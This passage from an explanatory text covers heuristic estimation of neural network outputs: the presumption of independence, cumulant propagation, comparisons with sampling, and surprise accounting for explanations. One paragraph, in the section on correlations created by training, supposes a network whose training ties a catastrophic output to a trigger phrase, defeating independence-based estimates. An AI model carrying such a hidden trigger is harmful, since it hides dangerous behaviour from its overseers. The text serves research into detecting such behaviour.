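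Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude. It shows where pieces could interact, but not how much an interaction changes the output, and unlike the crosscoder metric, it does not bound an error. The second layer had an especially large number of high values. It also had the fewest pieces in use, 848 compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers, and they suspect that the decomposition went wrong there.

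## Estimates that assume unexplained parts are independent

A proof limits the worst that the unexplained parts of a network could do, and an attack searches for it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose estimating what those parts probably do instead. When they know nothing about how two quantities are related, they treat the quantities as independent, so that the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

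E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

They call this default the presumption of independence, and they give it up as soon as someone points out a connection.

Suppose ten parts of a network each misfire on 10% of inputs, and the output is wrong only if all ten misfire together. If the misfires are independent, the probability of a wrong output is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion. If all ten parts misfire on the same inputs, the probability is 0.1. The ten separate probabilities don't rule out this second case, so a proof that uses only them can't give an upper bound below 0.1. The estimate that assumes independence is a billion times smaller than that bound, but it could be wrong if the misfires are not independent.

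### Guesses that new arguments can overturn

Mathematicians often make estimates by assuming independence. About 1 in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for this and for similar effects of other divisors raises the estimate by about 30%.

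The same reasoning fails badly for x and x + 1. It again predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

Christiano and his coauthors worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to predict AI systems' behavior from their internals. The Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, partly because it is hard to prove that no structure exists. The Center supported Gross and colleagues' proofs about the largest-of-four models, then analyzed the same kind of model by approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds.

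Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. With no arguments, it returns a default guess. They want its guesses to add up consistently, to be unaffected by irrelevant or repeated arguments, and to be consistent with proofs. For example, if an argument proves that a quantity is at least 0, the guess should not be negative. They knew of no estimator that met all their conditions.

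### Passing an estimate through a layer

For a neural network, the quantity is usually an average over inputs, such as the average loss or the frequency of some output. Covariance propagation estimates this average without running the network on any input. It starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates those of each layer in turn.

The method handles matrix multiplications exactly. If a layer's inputs have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying by W gives mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. The nonlinear functions require a guess because their effect depends on the whole distribution of their inputs, which the method treats as jointly normal.

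Take two ReLU neurons whose inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.6 between them:

- **Mean.** The average of ReLU(z) for a standard normal z is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.
- **Variance.** The average of z² is 1, and half of that comes from positive values, so the average squared output is 0.5. Subtracting 0.399² leaves a variance of 0.341.
- **Covariance.** The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its average slope here is 0.5. Multiplying the input covariance by both average slopes gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

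The exact covariance for normal inputs is about 0.180. The 0.15 is the first term of a power series in the input covariance, and adding the next term, 0.6²/(4π), gives 0.179.

Suppose the next layer adds the two outputs and applies another ReLU. The estimated sum has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 2 × 0.341 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.98. A normal variable with this mean and variance is negative 21% of the time, but the real sum is never negative. The method therefore estimates the mean after the second ReLU as 0.92, when it is still 0.80. The sum of hundreds of weakly related inputs is usually much closer to normal, so the method works better in wide networks.

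The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a general pattern that alternates between performing one step of a computation exactly and simplifying the result. The simplification keeps the description from growing exponentially, but it also introduces the errors.

### Which interactions the default sets to zero

Covariances describe only pairs of variables. Suppose X and Y are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three variables are independent, so every covariance between them is 0. But XYZ = X²Y², which is always 1, while covariance propagation would estimate its average as 0.

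Statisticians measure such relationships with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the part of a three-way average that the lower orders don't account for, and it equals 1 in this example. A normal distribution's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so treating activations as jointly normal assumes no interactions among three or more of them.

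Cumulant propagation relaxes this assumption by tracking cumulants of every order up to some limit K and setting the rest to 0. The number of cumulants grows quickly with K. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,896 distinct second-order cumulants, about 2.8 million third-order ones and about 183 million fourth-order ones.

MacLeod and colleagues extend the idea from products to any function, using an expansion by order like the one described at the start. For example, let f = xy, where x and y both average 2 and have a covariance of 0.5. On the input x = 5, y = 3, the output of 15 splits into four parts:

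- The average output is 2 × 2 + 0.5 = 4.5.
- x is 3 above its average, which adds 3 × 2 = 6 when y is average.
- y is 1 above its average, which adds 1 × 2 = 2 when x is average.
- The interaction is the remaining 2.5. It equals 3 × 1, the product of the two deviations, minus the covariance of 0.5.

An explanation that includes only the first three parts sets the interaction to 0 and predicts 12.5. The baseline here is the average input, whereas the earlier interaction formula used a baseline of 0.

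They also define an average interaction, the function's real average minus the average it would have if its inputs were independent. In the ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) example, suppose each input is on half the time. If the inputs are independent, both are on a quarter of the time and the average output is 0.25. If they always match, the average is 0.5 and the interaction is 0.25. If they are never on together, the average is 0 and the interaction is −0.25. Assuming independence therefore gives an estimate of 0.25 for the average output, while the worst-case upper limit is 0.5.

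Setting untracked terms to 0 can give impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z. If the covariance of X and Z is untracked and set to 0, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 7.2 + 0 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Since X and Z are both closely correlated with Y, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is a better guess for their covariance, and it raises the estimate to 0.42. Tracking every covariance also prevents the problem. Christiano and colleagues found that the same failure occurs with higher-order cumulants, where they know of no efficient fix.

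### Tests against sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with cumulant propagation. The networks tested have random weights, consist only of matrix multiplications and ReLUs, and take standard normal inputs. The researchers varied the width from 4 to 256 neurons and the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12, and used about 17 billion samples per network to get nearly exact averages for comparison.

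They divide the mean squared error by the variance of the network's output, so that sampling with N inputs has an error of exactly 1/N. An error 100 times smaller is therefore equivalent to 100 times as many samples. These are the results at width 256 for the most efficient versions of the method, compared with sampling that uses the same number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Error compared with sampling |
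|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The error is proportional to 1/n^K, where n is the width, so doubling the width cuts it by a factor of 8 when K is 3. It grows with depth, roughly in proportion to L^K for L hidden layers, whereas sampling error doesn't depend on depth. In narrow networks, tracking higher orders can make the estimate worse.

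Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error. The theorem holds for wide networks of fixed depth when the target error is small enough, and it assumes that the nonlinear functions are polynomials, which ReLU is not. In practice, the current code is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimized it for the hardware.

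The method depends on calculating the variances separately. In the ReLU example, the first term of the covariance series would give each neuron a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, so the later terms of the series become negligible. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink, and neither does the error from leaving those terms out of it. When Wu and colleagues removed the separate calculation and a related correction, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

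Cumulant propagation has a larger advantage over sampling for rare events. One test used networks of width 256 in which the final ReLU was replaced with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. If this probability is p, an estimate from N samples has a typical relative error of 1/√(Np). The error is 100% at p = 1/N, no better than guessing 0, and 1,000% at a hundredth of that probability. With the computation needed for about 5,700 samples, third-order cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 2 in a million. It remained better than sampling and the other methods tested down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million.

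### Correlations created by training

The theorem is about the average error over random weights, but training selects weights for their combined effect. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that particular higher-order relationships can become much more important in a trained network. For example, a network trained to compute Z = XY would have a large third-order cumulant because of the task itself.

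The problem is serious for safety because the most important correlations may be ones nobody has noticed. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update*, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18, far too small to measure by sampling. But suppose training has tied all three to the same trigger phrase. The probability is then 10^−6, which is a trillion times higher and equals the worst-case limit calculated from the separate probabilities.

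The error from treating a trained remainder as random can also be modest, as it was for the leftover attention scores in the largest-of-four model. But an estimate that assumes independence doesn't guarantee a limit on the error, however accurate such estimates have been on other networks.

There is little evidence from trained networks so far. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, estimates based on the models' internals did better than naive sampling in the Center's earlier research on rare outputs of language models. Importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for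 the oversampling, did better still.

### Revising the estimate

The main reply to this objection is that independence is only a starting point. When someone finds a correlation, the estimator should include it.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of this from their own work, where they tried to estimate the total weight of all routes that visit every point in a set once and return to the start. They imagined picking connections at random, and treated the requirement that every point has exactly one connection coming in as independent of the requirement that every point has exactly one going out. On some graphs, where a few connections had most of the weight, the estimate was much worse than a naive one.

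They had overlooked the chance of picking the same connection twice, which breaks both requirements at once. They corrected for this by dividing the estimate by the probability that no connection repeats. If each requirement holds with probability 0.05 and the probability of no repeats is 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.0025 to 0.025. The corrected estimates were usually much better.

They conjecture that there is a reason like this whenever an estimate fails badly. As evidence, they point to patterns that mathematicians noticed long before explaining them. In 1853 Chebyshev observed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic explanation, though apparently not for many decades. Even if such a reason always exists, a developer would need to find it before the network does any damage.

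Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, half of them 1 and half −1, and the estimator guesses 0 for any term it hasn't seen. It first estimates the sum as 0, which is correct. Someone who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate to 5,000 without saying anything false. Proofs don't have this weakness, because another valid bound can only narrow the range.

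Having two sides take turns revealing terms doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 terms are 2 and 2,000 are −1, so the sum is again 0. After each side has revealed 500 terms, the guess is 1,000 − 500 = 500, because each positive term moves it twice as far as each negative one. Christiano and colleagues think such failures are limited to badly behaved quantities, but they have no precise way to identify those quantities.

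### Scoring an explanation in bits

An estimator that accepts new arguments also needs a way to judge them. An explanation that lists the network's output on every input would make the estimate exact without explaining anything. The Alignment Research Center proposes a score called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

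Both parts are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. The first counts how many things in the explanation just happened to be true. The second measures how unlikely the behavior still is once we know the explanation. They correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but we can add them because they have the same units.

The Center's example is a circuit with 8 on/off inputs, which feed two halves made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

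| What the explanation includes | Surprise of explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates in the two halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each "true" has an estimated probability of 0.5. An OR gate outputs "true" for three of its four possible input pairs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR raises the estimate to 0.75. The pattern of NOT gates implies that the two halves tend to disagree, which raises it to 0.78. The last row shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always true. This explanation is a proof, although the score doesn't require one.

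The score could help researchers tell when to stop looking for correlations. If the total surprise is about equal to the amount of selection that went into producing the behavior, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If the surprise is much larger, they have probably missed some structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes surprise accounting as still informal, so researchers cannot yet run this test on a language model.

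For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center wants an algorithm to build the explanation during training, recording structure as it forms. The Center conjectures that every network has an explanation, about as long as the network itself, that lets an estimate match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation. People might not be able to read such an explanation, and the estimator would not have to check that it is true. Unlike a proof, the explanation would therefore require trust in the algorithm that built it, which the Center considers acceptable because that algorithm would have had access to the whole of training.

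The first trained case the Center has tried is a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained. The Center doesn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Its partial solution includes the important higher-order terms in the explanation, but the estimator then has to sum an infinite series of their combinations. The Center had not found an efficient way to do that when it described the work in 2025.
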